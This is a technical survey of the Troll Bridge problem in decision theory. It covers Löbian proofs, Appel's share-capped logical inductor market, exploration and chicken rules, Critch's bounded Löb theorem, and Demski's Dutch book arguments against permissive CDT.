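The loophole also undermines the argument that a rich trader can keep an agent taking the $5 note by betting that the $10 note is worthless. When a proof appears that taking the $10 note pays $10, a small trader can bet an enormous amount on it, and the agent takes the $10. But now a proof that an action pays well causes the agent to take that action, and Löbian arguments rely on this kind of link. Appel strongly suspected that one could make any given logical inductor settle on either note by arranging the order in which proofs appear. If so, the spurious proofs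 of the 5-and-10 problem can return in a setting that seemed free of them.

### Capping the number of shares

Appel's repair limits the number of shares a trader can move, instead of the amount it can lose:

shares traded = shares wanted ÷ max(1, shares wanted / worst-case wealth)

Worst-case wealth is the trader's budget plus the lowest possible value of its past trades. A trader with $1 can now buy at most one share of φ, whether or not anyone has proved φ.

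Strictly speaking, the resulting market is not a logical inductor, because a fast trader from outside the market could exploit it. Suppose that on day n, sentences with published proofs cost 1/n² dollars less than they should. An outside trader that buys n² shares each day makes $1 a day forever, without risk. A trader under the cap can buy only as many shares as it has dollars, so its wealth grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/n² on day n. The product of these factors over all days is about 3.68, so a capped trader that starts with $1 never has more than about $3.68 and may never be rich enough to correct the prices.

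Appel argued that the market nonetheless keeps every good property that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors. For each property, their proof describes a trader that would make unlimited profits if the property failed. Nearly all of these traders keep their orders smaller than their wealth plus a constant, as a side effect of staying out of debt. The few exceptions still work if they trade at most one share a day.

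### A trader that keeps the agent crossing

With the cap in place, Appel could carry out Christiano's test. One trader, the enforcer, starts with a large budget of X dollars. It waits until the market's value for staying off the bridge has settled to within 0.005 of the correct 0.5. It then buys contracts that pay $1 if the agent crosses safely, pay nothing if the bridge explodes, and are void if the agent stays off. It starts buying when the price drops below 51 cents, and would commit its whole budget by the time the price fell to 50.5 cents.

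As long as the enforcer has money left, the market assigns a value above 0.505 to crossing and below 0.505 to not crossing, so the agent crosses every day it isn't exploring.

The other traders could push the price down only by selling more contracts than the enforcer can buy. Appel proved that at the start, together they can trade at most seven shares a day. This limit rises by one share for each dollar that the enforcer is certain to have lost, so an enforcer with $1,000 can buy everything they sell for a long time. Without the limit, a single proof could lead them to place an order too large for any fixed budget to match.

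The odds also favour the enforcer. A contract bought at 51 cents gains 49 cents when the agent crosses safely and loses 51 cents when the bridge explodes. At the earlier 1% exploration rate, the average gain is 0.99 × 49 − 0.005 × 51, or about 48 cents a contract. The other traders are like a gambler who starts with $7, plays against a casino at terrible odds, and has to end up as rich as the casino.

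When a reader later asked how this blocks the Löbian proof, Appel answered that the cap can make line 4 false. If a proof of L appeared, the traders who believed it might be unable to move the price far enough, and the agent would cross anyway. Nobody can then show that a proof of L implies L, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof of L never appears.

### What the construction needs

Appel's conclusion is that for any probability short of certainty, some budget X is large enough to give the agent at least that probability of crossing on every non-exploring day after the enforcer wakes up. The argument has several conditions:

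- The comparison with a casino has to hold. Appel was extremely confident that a much poorer gambler facing bad odds would very probably never catch up, but hadn't found or proved the exact theorem.
- Exploration has to behave as though it were truly random.
- The theorem prover can't favour bad news. If it published the explosions promptly and held back the safe crossings, the enforcer would go broke while being right. Showing the agent each day's payoff straight after its choice avoids this.
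- Each day's payoff has to remain completely uncertain until a proof of that payoff appears.

Appel expected the last condition to make little difference, but it matters for the Löbian argument because it excludes the proof at issue, a general proof, published in advance, that crossing leads to an explosion. The cap gives a reason why such a proof might not exist, but the calculation of the enforcer's odds assumes that none will appear.

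Even if all the conditions hold, a capped market only makes crossing possible. The designer has to include a rich trader that makes the right bets and activate it at the right time. Without that trader, the agent may start out staying off the bridge, and its exploration will confirm the habit. The cap also protects rich traders that make bad bets. If the agent doesn't explore, one of these traders can again make it take the $5 note, because small traders can no longer use a proof to overwhelm the rich one.

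Appel called the construction "horribly hacky" and expected the true solution to work without exploration. The construction also has little to do with decorrelation, since the agent's choice can still be predicted and the troll can still detect exploration. The agent crosses because it can remain confident in crossing even after a proof that crossing is bad.

### Löb's theorem for beliefs that are nearly certain

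More generally, Löb's theorem fails if we read □X as confident belief ("P(X) is at least 0.95") instead of proof ("PA proves X").

One cause is that small doubts add up. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the rule that □(Y → X) and □Y together give □X. Imagine 100 equally likely cases. In five, Y and X are both false; in another five, Y is true and X is false; and in the remaining 90, both are true. Y has a probability of 0.95, and so does Y → X, which is false only in the second group. But X has a probability of only 0.90, so the rule fails.

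In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski worked this out for any threshold. Two beliefs that each meet the threshold guarantee only a weaker belief in what follows from them together, but the proof of Löb's theorem has to end with a belief as strong as the ones it started with.

In that proof, Y is a statement about what the agent believes. If the agent were certain of its own probabilities, Y would have a probability of 1 and the proof would go through. But no agent can know all its own probabilities exactly. For example, the sentence that decides when an agent explores is "my price is below ε". An agent that knew this price exactly would know whether the sentence was true, and the price would be wrong either way. To stay coherent, the agent has to be slightly unsure of its own probabilities, and this is enough to block the proof.

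A contradiction ⊥ also provides a direct counterexample. A coherent agent gives ⊥ a probability of 0 and can know that it does. If □ means a probability of at least 0.95, the agent then knows that □⊥ is false, so it can establish □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, it would then have to accept ⊥, which it rejects. PA avoids this only because it can't disprove □⊥ when □ means provability.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) explains the difference in terms of trust. Löb's theorem makes trusting one's own belief in X equivalent to believing X when belief means provability, but this equivalence doesn't hold for probabilities. A forecaster can think her estimate of the chance of snow is very probably accurate while giving snow only a 1% chance.

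This failure alone doesn't get an agent across the bridge. In the argument about L, □ still means that PA proves something, and Löb's theorem still holds for PA whatever the agent's probabilities are. *Troll Bridge* points out that the argument doesn't require the agent to know every logical truth, only to respect the proofs it can see and eventually see this one.

A reader objected that a limited search can prove only finitely many things, so Löb's theorem shouldn't apply to it. Demski answered that a limited search in PA can still prove a version of the theorem about itself, given some extra assumptions, and pointed to work by Andrew Critch. Limited computing power is therefore not enough to avoid the problem. The agent also needs some slack between seeing a proof and acting on it, which Appel's cap provides.

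A related theorem, Payor's lemma, may carry over to probabilities. It states that if □(□X → X) → X is provable, then X is provable. Demski derived a probabilistic version from assumptions that he wasn't sure were consistent. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) argued that a known system satisfies them, but Demski replied that one step of the argument was false.

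Even if the lemma holds, it doesn't obviously restore the Troll Bridge argument. Suppose an agent confidently crosses on a day when the bridge is safe. It knows that it doesn't believe L, so it is confident of "if I believe L, then L", because the if-part is false. But L is false, since the agent crosses safely, so L doesn't follow from that confidence as the lemma would require.

### Is it reasonable to be loose about logic?

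An agent respects logic, in Demski's sense, if it gives probability 1 to what it can prove or probability 0 to what it can refute. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he accepted that an agent with a looser relationship to logic can escape the Löbian proof, but he objected that no principle of good reasoning justifies the looseness.

The outside trader in Appel's market makes $1 a day from slow prices, which it could not do if the prices were better. The loss may be small, but the market gets nothing for it, so a designer who cared only about accurate beliefs would raise the cap. If the cap kept rising, small traders could eventually overwhelm the enforcer as soon as a proof appeared. The agent's beliefs would have improved by every epistemic standard, yet it might now refuse to cross the bridge and get 0.5 a day instead of 1. Demski called stopping just short of that point an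 "unprincipled exception", because all the principles he knew of favoured tightening and none explained why an agent should stop there.

A commenter questioned the standard, asking why it should matter that traders could exploit an agent's beliefs if nobody in the agent's environment can make those trades. On this view, rules for belief are justified only if they help the agent act well. Demski conceded that this was a weakness of judging beliefs by imaginary bets, though he thought the method had led to too many attractive results to give up. He also declined to call an agent defective for not respecting logic, and didn't think he could name a decision problem on which it would do badly. But he thought such an agent was less informative to study, because it might cross the bridge without anyone learning what was wrong with the reasoning against crossing.

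But the practical defence doesn't yet justify the cap. The cap lets the agent keep bad opinions as well as good ones despite proofs against them, so its value depends on which opinions the designer put in at the start. Demski still found the approach interesting, and thought it worth pursuing if someone could find a principled reason for loosening the agent's respect for logic in this case.

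## 2018–2019: Versions that punish randomising and exploring

Appel's market gets an agent across the bridge by letting it disbelieve a proof, which the agents that Demski described in 2019 can't do. The first version of *Troll Bridge* covered only the agent that acts on proofs, and several readers replied that an agent with probabilities would cross, because it could treat an inconsistency in PA as a small risk. Demski then extended the post to agents that have probabilities and agents that explore, both of which also refuse to cross.

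### An agent that weighs risks

Crossing safely is again worth 10, an explosion −10 and staying off 0. The agent has a probability P for every sentence, and it gives probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. It works through three clauses in order:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(not cross) = 0, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay off if there is a tie.

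The first two clauses are a chicken rule for probabilities. The agent needs them because an action with probability 0 has no conditional expectation. If the agent crosses because of clause 1, the troll blows up the bridge.

Let L again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The version of the argument in Demski's post omits several steps, which we can fill in. The argument takes place in PA, which can prove from the agent's design that the agent assigns probability 0 to whatever PA refutes.

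1. Suppose □L, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only through clause 1 or clause 3.
3. Suppose P(cross) is above 0. PA refutes "the agent crosses and U is not −10", so this has probability 0. The conditional expectation of crossing is therefore exactly −10.
4. PA proves from the world's code that staying off yields 0. So staying off looks better, and clause 3 doesn't make the agent cross.
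5. So P(cross) = 0, and the agent crossed through clause 1. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that □L → L. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

The agent is certain of L, so it values crossing at −10 and doesn't cross. If PA is sound and the agent assigns nonzero probability to everything PA can't refute, clause 1 never applies and the troll never has a reason to act.

Demski also considered an agent that crosses when its options tie, and proposed that the troll punish crossing because of a tie too. The proof doesn't seem to need this change, because once PA proves L, the agent compares −10 with 0 and no tie arises.

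### A loss of one millionth

One reader blamed the refusal on excessive caution. The reader argued that an agent built on logical induction has some confidence in PA's consistency, so it should cross if it values the 10 enough and doesn't mind the explosion too much.

The size of the loss makes no difference to the proof. If the loss in L is 0.000001 instead of 10, line 4 compares −0.000001 with 0, and staying off the bridge still looks better. The agent then gives up a gain of 10 to avoid a loss ten million times smaller.

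The argument requires the explosion to be worse than staying off the bridge. Suppose the explosion were worth +0.000001. If PA proved that crossing yields 0.000001, the agent would cross through clause 3. That is a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and the agent would get 10. A proof that crossing ends in an explosion would then no longer cause one, and the step from □L to L would fail. The agent's refusal to cross depends only on how it ranks the outcomes, whereas a sensible estimate of risk would also depend on how much their values differ.

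Demski calls the probabilistic agent's reasoning "absolutely circular" and judges it more harshly than the proof-based agent's. The probabilistic agent can cross as a calculated risk, so it has no independent reason to distrust a crossing that it can't justify with a proof. Even if it started out thinking that crossing was probably foolish, it would have no grounds for certainty.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

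The agent could learn that the bridge is safe by crossing it now and then. But the troll punishes crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea, and exploration is such a reason. Demski connects the chicken rule to exploration through a series of small changes:

| Rule | The agent takes an action if | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Original chicken rule | PA proves that it won't take it | Never, if PA is sound |
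| Zero-probability rule | It gives the action probability 0 | Never, if PA is sound and the agent gives some probability to whatever PA can't refute |
| Threshold rule | It gives the action a probability below ε | In about an ε share of rounds, for an action it would otherwise avoid |
| Random exploration | An outside source of randomness selects it | In a fixed share of rounds |

A troll that punishes either of the first two rules never has to blow up the bridge, but a troll that punishes either of the last two regularly blows it up.

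Demski's exploring agent faces the bridge many times and learns from the results. In a small share of rounds, it explores by flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. In the other rounds, it follows the three clauses above, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent.

The proof barely changes. Suppose PA proves L for a particular round and the agent crosses in that round. The agent can prove what both actions yield, and staying off yields more, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better. Either it was exploring, or PA is inconsistent and the agent gives every sentence, including "cross", probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So □L implies L, and PA proves L.

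Refusing to cross greatly lowers the agent's average payoff. Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds, so that it makes an exploratory crossing in 1% of them. If it crossed in every round in which it didn't explore, it would average 0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.7 a round. An agent that refuses still explores and still gets blown up in 1% of rounds, so it averages −0.1. It learns from exploring only that exploratory crossings are dangerous.

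### Crossing safely until the proof arrives

Demski's proofs so far assume that the agent respects every proof that exists, but an LIDT agent respects proofs only as its market incorporates them. He reports that such an agent, if it explores, may cross for a long time, reliably collecting 10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. He found this even more frustrating than the other cases.

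A long record of safe crossings doesn't contradict the proof, because the record covers only past days and L is about a day on which the agent has yet to choose. If the agent doesn't cross that day, L is true because its "if" clause is false. The proof of L therefore leads the agent to stop crossing despite its safe record.

*Troll Bridge* omits the proof for this case, which Demski described as more complicated. The nearest published argument is a sketch in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which he hadn't checked in detail. It assumes that the market's prices reflect a proof as soon as it appears, but Appel showed in *Passing Troll Bridge* that this assumption can fail when traders are capped. The reported result is therefore plausible for ordinary logical inductors, but it doesn't hold for every market with similar guarantees, and nobody appears to have published a full proof.

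### Why limited computing power doesn't help

The reader who objected that Löb's theorem can't apply to a limited agent considered two meanings of □L. If □L means that a proof of L exists, a limited agent may not have found the proof and could still cross because crossing looks good, so □L doesn't imply L. If □L means that the agent's own search finds a proof, then □L does imply L, but the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover such a search.

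In reply, Demski recommended a version of the theorem that keeps the second meaning. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) writes □ₖX for "X has a proof of at most k characters". PA can prove statements about this limited search even though the search can't find everything PA proves.

Critch's theorem covers a family of sentences p(1), p(2), p(3) and so on, with a limit f(k) on the length of proofs of p(k). Suppose PA proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, if f(k) grows fast enough, there is some number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for every k above k̂. Growing faster than every multiple of the logarithm of k is enough if checking a proof takes a number of characters proportional to the proof's length, which Critch thought reasonable for practical theorem provers.

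The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a second limit g(k), which also grows faster than the logarithm but is enough smaller than f(k) to leave room for the steps below. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a sentence S(k) equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. PA can check that proof, and it can combine the check with the definition of S(k) to prove p(k).
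2. The combined proof is longer than g(k), but for large enough k it still fits within f(k).
3. By assumption, a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters makes p(k) true. So if S(k) has a proof within g(k), then p(k). This is S(k) itself.
4. Lines 1 to 3 form a single proof that covers all large k. To turn it into a proof of S(k) for one particular k, PA mainly has to write out the digits of k, so the length grows only with the logarithm of k.
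5. For large enough k, this is within g(k). The if-part of S(k) is therefore true, and p(k) follows.

Because of line 4, limited computing power is weak protection. As k grows, the search limit grows faster than the length of the proof, so the proof eventually fits within the limit.

Critch applied the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma. His program FairBotₖ reads the other player's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters, with some allowance for the length of that code, that the other player will cooperate. When two copies meet, both cooperate for large k, because a short enough proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and they either predicted that each copy would wait for the other until both searches ran out and both defected, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.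 The same kind of loop keeps an agent off the bridge, but here it benefits both players.

We can apply the theorem to the bridge by letting p(n) be "if the agent crosses on day n, the bridge explodes" and f(n) be the length of the longest proofs the market has processed by day n. In the example from the 2016 work on logical induction, the market has processed every proof of at most n characters by day n, which is far more than the theorem requires. Suppose PA can also prove that the market's prices agree with any such proof in time for that day's choice. Then PA proves, for every day after a certain point, that crossing leads to an explosion. Before that point, the theorem does not rule out crossing. This matches the behaviour Demski reported, but it depends on the same assumption about prices as his sketch.

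It doesn't show when the agent stops. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion must be than the proof of its premise. Critch's proof also requires PA to prove that some functions eventually outgrow others, and Levine lists establishing this "internal domination" for a specific proof system as remaining work. Until someone does, no explicit value of k̂ follows for two FairBots or for an agent at the bridge.

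*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) checks arguments of this type by computer. It uses the proof checker Lean to formalise games between programs that read each other's code and search for proofs of limited length. Bounded Löb is one of its methods. The matchups it leaves open all depend on whether a proof system can show, in k characters or fewer, that a given false sentence has no proof of k characters or fewer.

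### Could the agent decline to look?

If finding the proof is the danger, the agent might try not to find it. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* said that they would cross by reasoning, "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine if I cross", and then thinking no further about it. The commenter suggested building this into an EDT agent by adding an action, "stop thinking about this", which the agent would regularly consider taking.

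Demski objected that ordinary EDT has to finish calculating its expectations before it can choose, so an agent that interrupts the calculation is following some other theory, which nobody has specified. He added that the agent would have to stop very early, because the Löbian proof is short, and that a logical inductor's early beliefs are unreliable. An agent that wrongly decided some line of thought was harmful would have no way to correct the mistake.

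The commenter's second idea was to let the agent, after finding the proof, restore its earlier beliefs, mark that line of reasoning as forbidden, and think about something else. An agent that did this after every piece of bad news would soon delude itself, so it would use its ordinary decision procedure to choose when to go back.

Demski doubted that the restored beliefs could be innocent. If the agent restores them exactly, it repeats the same reasoning. If it adds a mark, it may infer from the mark's presence what it has forgotten. He also described a case in which forgetting makes things worse. A powerful predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent ever realises that this scheme exists. An agent that never thinks of the scheme is safe, but one that thinks of it and then erases the thought no longer knows which action earns the reward, and the predictor still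 punishes it for taking any other.

### What the proof does to decorrelation

An agent that decorrelates its actions tries to make crossing independent of the trigger. Once PA has proved that crossing implies the trigger, the two can be independent only if crossing has probability 0 or the trigger has probability 1.

An agent that respects the proof gives probability 0 to crossing without the trigger, so P(cross and trigger) = P(cross). Independence requires that P(cross and trigger) = P(cross) × P(trigger). Together these give

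P(cross) × (1 − P(trigger)) = 0

So either P(cross) = 0 or P(trigger) = 1. If P(cross) = 0, expected utility conditional on crossing is undefined, and a chicken rule makes the agent cross for exactly the reason the troll punishes. If P(trigger) = 1, crossing and the trigger are independent, but only because the agent is sure the trigger is true whatever it does, so it values crossing at −10.

LICDT judges actions by exploration days alone, so it ends up in the second situation if the troll punishes exploration. Its choice on those days is independent of the trigger, because the trigger is exploration itself and is present on all of them. The agent is in effect running a valid randomised trial, in which the bridge always explodes. However, that result doesn't hold on the non-exploration days, when the agent would use it.

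Giving the agent a better clause to keep its action independent of its predictors can still fail to prevent a proof of L. To stop P(cross) from falling to zero, the clause must sometimes make the agent cross when its estimates favour staying off. Suppose a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of the clause. If PA proves L and the agent's estimates are consistent with the proof, they favour staying off. An agent that crosses anyway must be following the clause, so the bridge explodes. This shows that □L → L, so PA proves L by Löb's theorem.

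This argument extends Demski's and assumes that PA can prove how the agent works, that the troll can detect which clause produced the crossing, and that the agent's estimates obey proofs. An agent that chooses its own odds of crossing and then flips a weighted coin has no separate clause, but that alone doesn't let it escape. If it has proved L, the best odds of crossing are zero. It would still cross sometimes only if a rule forbade such extreme odds, and a troll can punish crossings caused by that rule.

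Stiennon similarly thought that his own 2018 agent, which holds fixed a variable independent of its action, would not cross. Judging by the design, this is because the agent, when it expects not to cross, evaluates crossing by an early market's estimate of what happens when it crosses while exploring. A troll that punishes exploration makes that estimate as bad as possible.

Stiennon also suggested exploring at every time step, though he hadn't tested the idea. This might remove the troll's easiest target, since exploratory crossings would no longer be a separate class. But if the agent still ranked its actions, a troll could look for crossings that went against the ranking. If the troll blew up the bridge after every exploratory crossing, no crossing would be safe, and the agent would be right to refuse.

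### Is the problem unfair?

In April 2018, two months after showing how a market could get an agent across the bridge, Appel argued in *Musings on Exploration* that the version of Troll Bridge with exploration was a bad argument against agents that explore. Almost any agent that learns must sometimes try an action whose value it doesn't know, and someone who understands how it explores can design a troll to punish it.

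Appel went through the standard algorithms for bandit problems. Some choose at random in a small share of rounds, and a troll can blow up the bridge in those rounds. Others give each option a bonus for the information that trying it would provide, and a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is above a certain level. A third type overestimates options it hasn't tried and occasionally returns to options it has rarely taken. If an algorithm of this type starts out badly underestimating the bridge, a troll that punishes its exploration can permanently keep it off the bridge. Appel suspected that even a person might fail against a troll that reacted to the thought of trying something unusual just to see what happens.

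Randomised trials are one of the best ways to find out what causes what, and this troll interferes with them. Appel thought we shouldn't demand good performance in an environment that disables a key ability needed to perform well there.

Appel allowed one possible exception, Thompson sampling. An agent using this method keeps a range of hypotheses about how good each option is. In each round it draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by plausibility, and takes the option that is best under that hypothesis. A commenter replied that this is still randomising, so a troll can punish it. Appel answered that the troll needs two distinct causes of crossing, a belief that crossing is best and a separate decision to explore, and that Thompson sampling has only one procedure. But Appel conceded that a variant would work, in which the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses when crossing isn't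 the agent's highest-ranked action.

Even that troll doesn't defeat every Thompson sampler, because the outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that initially ranks crossing first finds the bridge safe each time, grows more confident and keeps crossing. If the agent initially ranks crossing second, the troll blows it up whenever it tries to cross, and it soon stops trying.

Demski uses this dependence to separate such cases from the real problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he proposes two tests, one of which is whether the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs. A troll that punishes exploration fails this test if the agent learns purely from experience, without logical reasoning, because such an agent keeps crossing forever if it starts out optimistic. If an agent refused only because it thought PA was probably inconsistent, Demski would also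 find that reasonable.

The other test is whether the agent could still have crossed safely. If the troll also punishes any crossing that a history of safe crossings doesn't support, an agent that learns from experience will fail regardless of its starting beliefs. But then no agent can build up such a history, and every crossing ends in an explosion. Demski compares the agent's refusal to cross to keeping your hand out of a fire that burns you every time. The agent has no better option, so its refusal doesn't show a fault in its reasoning.

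The Löbian versions pass both tests. The proof of L doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks an inconsistency is, and the bridge would hold if the agent crossed because it expected to gain by crossing. Appel's complaint also doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent with three clauses, which never explores. If PA is sound, the troll never interferes with any experiment. Appel's complaint is stronger for the exploring agent, whose trials the troll does spoil. But spoiled trials don't explain why an agent would stop crossing after years of safe deliberate crossings.

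Whether the problem is fair also depends on what counts as a bad reason to cross. The commenter who wanted to stop thinking about the bridge asked for a definition under which EDT fails but at least one other theory doesn't. The commenter argued that if, for example, crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad counts as crossing for a bad reason, then no agent gets across, however it estimates the consequences of its actions.

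Demski thought this definition assumed the answer, because it punishes any agent whose estimates differ from what it can prove, and the question is whether estimates may differ from proofs. He preferred to choose a trigger for each theory that the theory's own supporters would agree looks bad. For example, someone who thinks agents should act on proofs ought to agree that a contradiction in PA is a bad basis for action. This is fair to each theory by its own standards, but it means no single troll tests them all. Demski accepted that the problem might be too hard for any theory. He still thought it useful, because theories of counterfactuals are easier to examine in simple, outlandish cases than in realistic ones.

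Appel defended exploring agents against the troll, but in the same post rejected exploration steps because they would eventually include catastrophic actions. Appel expected that an agent able to change its own code would remove these steps and explore only when it expected the value of the information to outweigh the downsides of exploring.

Demski wasn't convinced that the agent would remove exploration or the chicken rule. An agent that can see that exploration is useful has a reason to keep it, and without the chicken rule it may be unable to reason about the alternatives. But he thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could start with the chicken rule, use it to reason about the rule itself, and decide to suspend it in cases like Troll Bridge. He compared this decision to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. What the agent would do if it saw a proof of its own action affects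 how well it can reason when it sees no such proof, so it has to choose a response to a situation it expects never to face.

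## 2020–2026: Counterfactuals that may disagree with proofs

The agents that stay off the bridge because of a Löbian proof all estimate the value of crossing by adding "I cross" to what they know and seeing what follows, so they treat a proof that crossing leads to an explosion as decisive. Appel's market avoids this by letting beliefs lag behind proofs, which Demski considers unprincipled. An agent could instead believe everything it proves and get its counterfactuals in some other way. Demski argued for this approach in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, although he hadn't yet constructed a theory that implements it.

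### The step that fails

L is again the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". In the argument about the probabilistic agent, a proof of L lowers the expectation of U conditional on crossing to −10. An agent that crosses anyway must therefore have a bad reason, so the troll blows up the bridge.

Now suppose the agent chooses by counterfactuals that a proof of L need not change. Even if PA proves L, the agent may still value crossing at 10. It then crosses because crossing looks good, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and U = 10. We can no longer derive L from □L, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

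Demski's simplest example is an agent whose counterfactuals happen to assign 10 to crossing and 0 to staying off. If we treat those values as fixed, we can check the result against the troll that acts when PA is inconsistent.

1. The agent compares 10 with 0 and crosses, whatever PA proves. PA can prove this from the agent's code.
2. Since the agent is sure to cross, L amounts to "U = −10", which amounts to □⊥.
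3. The premise that Löb's theorem needs, □L → L, therefore amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that premise only if it also proves □⊥. If PA is sound, it doesn't, because □⊥ is false.

So PA doesn't prove L, and nothing forces the agent's conditional expectation down to −10. The agent would cross whether or not PA was consistent, so crossing is no evidence of an inconsistency. If the agent gives □⊥ a probability of 1%, crossing has the conditional expectation of 9.8 that decorrelation was supposed to secure, and the agent gets it without randomising. (For an exact match, its counterfactual should be 9.8 too.)

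One reader thought the proof went wrong earlier, when it supposed both that the agent crosses and that PA proves crossing is bad. The reader argued that we can't suppose both if PA is consistent. Demski answered that logic lets us suppose anything, as long as we treat the conclusions as holding only under that supposition. For example, the usual proof that A implies not-not-A supposes A and then not-A.

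The reader also offered a parody that replaces "U = −10" with "1 = 2", so that crossing would seem to imply 1 = 2. Demski showed that the parody fails because, if PA proves "if the agent crosses, 1 = 2" and the agent crosses, it follows only that PA proves 1 = 2, not that 1 = 2. The original proof doesn't have this gap, because the troll actually blows up the bridge if PA proves a contradiction.

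### Permissive CDT

Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in the broad sense. Demski long resisted it because he doubted that anyone could say which counterfactuals were correct, especially counterfactuals about logic, but he eventually realised that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to say which were correct.

Demski compares Eisenstat's view of counterfactuals with probability theory. The people who invented the axioms of probability made progress by leaving beliefs up to the individual and looking for a few rules of coherence, such as P(not A) = 1 − P(A). They would have got stuck if they had first tried to settle what everyone ought to believe in every situation. On Eisenstat's view, counterfactuals are subjective in the same way, and the task is to find the rules they must obey.

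Demski calls the most liberal version permissive CDT. It has a basic counterfactual C(A|B), meaning that A would be the case if B were, and one required axiom:

C(A|B) & B → A

If B is true, whatever the counterfactual predicted must also be true. An agent can therefore test "if I crossed, I would get 10" by crossing. Permissive CDT may have other axioms, as long as they allow taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem as a reasonable choice. It has no chicken rule, because C(A|B) makes sense even if the agent is certain that B is false. It also has no forced exploration, since an agent that had to try everything would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. The agent experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting.

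If the agent at the bridge holds that it would get 10 by crossing, the axiom implies that if it crosses, U = 10. L implies that if it crosses, U = −10. Together they imply only that it doesn't cross. So an agent that had proved L and kept its counterfactual would be certain that it wouldn't cross, and would then cross. A chicken rule would fire in this state, but the agent has no such rule. It also never gets into this state if PA doesn't prove L.

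Some additional axioms are unsafe. For example, if we required C(A|B) whenever PA proves B → A, a proof of L would set the counterfactual to −10, and the original argument would work again. Demski lists as an open question which axioms an agent can have and still cross.

### A Dutch book against free counterfactuals

Demski thinks permissive CDT allows too much, because it lets counterfactuals differ from conditional expectations. His main argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens.

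For example, in a small version of Newcomb's problem, the first box holds $1 and a perfect predictor puts either $10 or nothing in the second. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it will take only the second box. Conditional on doing so, it expects $10. But its counterfactuals treat the contents of the box as already fixed, so it thinks taking only the second box would yield 0.2 × $10 = $2.

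1. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a certificate for $1. If the agent takes one box, the certificate pays its winnings from the box minus $2. If it takes both, the certificate pays nothing.
2. The agent sees a 20% chance of receiving $10 − $2 = $8, which is worth $1.60. It buys the certificate.
3. As the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for 50 cents.
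4. If the agent considers taking both boxes, the certificate is worthless, so selling is better.
5. If it considers taking one box, its counterfactual says that it would win $2. The certificate would then pay $2 − $2 = 0, so selling is again better.
6. The agent sells whatever it chooses, and has lost 50 cents.

An agent whose counterfactual for taking one box was $10 would value the certificate at $8 in line 5 and keep it. The bookmaker can shrink all the sums until the bets are too small to affect the agent's choice of boxes.

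The bookmaker uses only the agent's own estimates and doesn't know which action the agent will take. A defender of CDT might say that, between the two offers, the agent learns what it is doing. Demski replies that considering an action isn't the same as learning that one will take it. And even if the agent did learn something, it shouldn't have bought a bet that it would sell at a loss whatever it learned.

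In a related argument, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent that follows CDT loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book over time.

Demski's argument applies only to actions with nonzero probability. If the chance of taking one box were 1%, the counterfactual would be 10 cents and the certificate would be worth 0.01 × $9.90, or about 10 cents. If the chance were zero, the certificate would be worth nothing, and the bookmaker couldn't sell it. An agent that had proved L and kept its counterfactual at 10 would likewise assign zero probability to crossing. The bookmaker therefore can't exploit the disagreement between counterfactual and proof that gets the agent across the bridge.

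A commenter asked where the probability of the other action comes from. Suppose the agent always chooses both boxes and takes one box only when forced to explore. It sells the certificate when its own choice goes through, but on exploration rounds it may still hold the certificate and collect the $8, so it has no guaranteed loss. Demski replied that CDT is supposed to advise every agent, including those that explore, and that it would still advise accepting the losing bets even if this agent's code doesn't follow that advice.

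Demski conceded that the argument shows very little about an agent that knows exactly what it will do. It shows only that such an agent's counterfactual for the action it takes should match what it expects to get, which a defender of CDT can accept. But he thinks that realistic agents usually don't have this knowledge. A logical inductor, for example, is uncertain of its own prices, so it often can't tell in advance which action it will rate best. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like permissive CDT, eventually accepted the Dutch book argument.

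### An agent that never learns to take one box

Demski also objects that permissive CDT may prevent an agent from learning. He imagines the agent's counterfactuals as prices in a logical inductor, where two groups of traders bet differently on the $1 and $10 boxes. The physical traders bet as if the contents are fixed, so that taking both boxes always yields $1 more. The logical traders bet as if the prediction changes with the choice, so that taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1.

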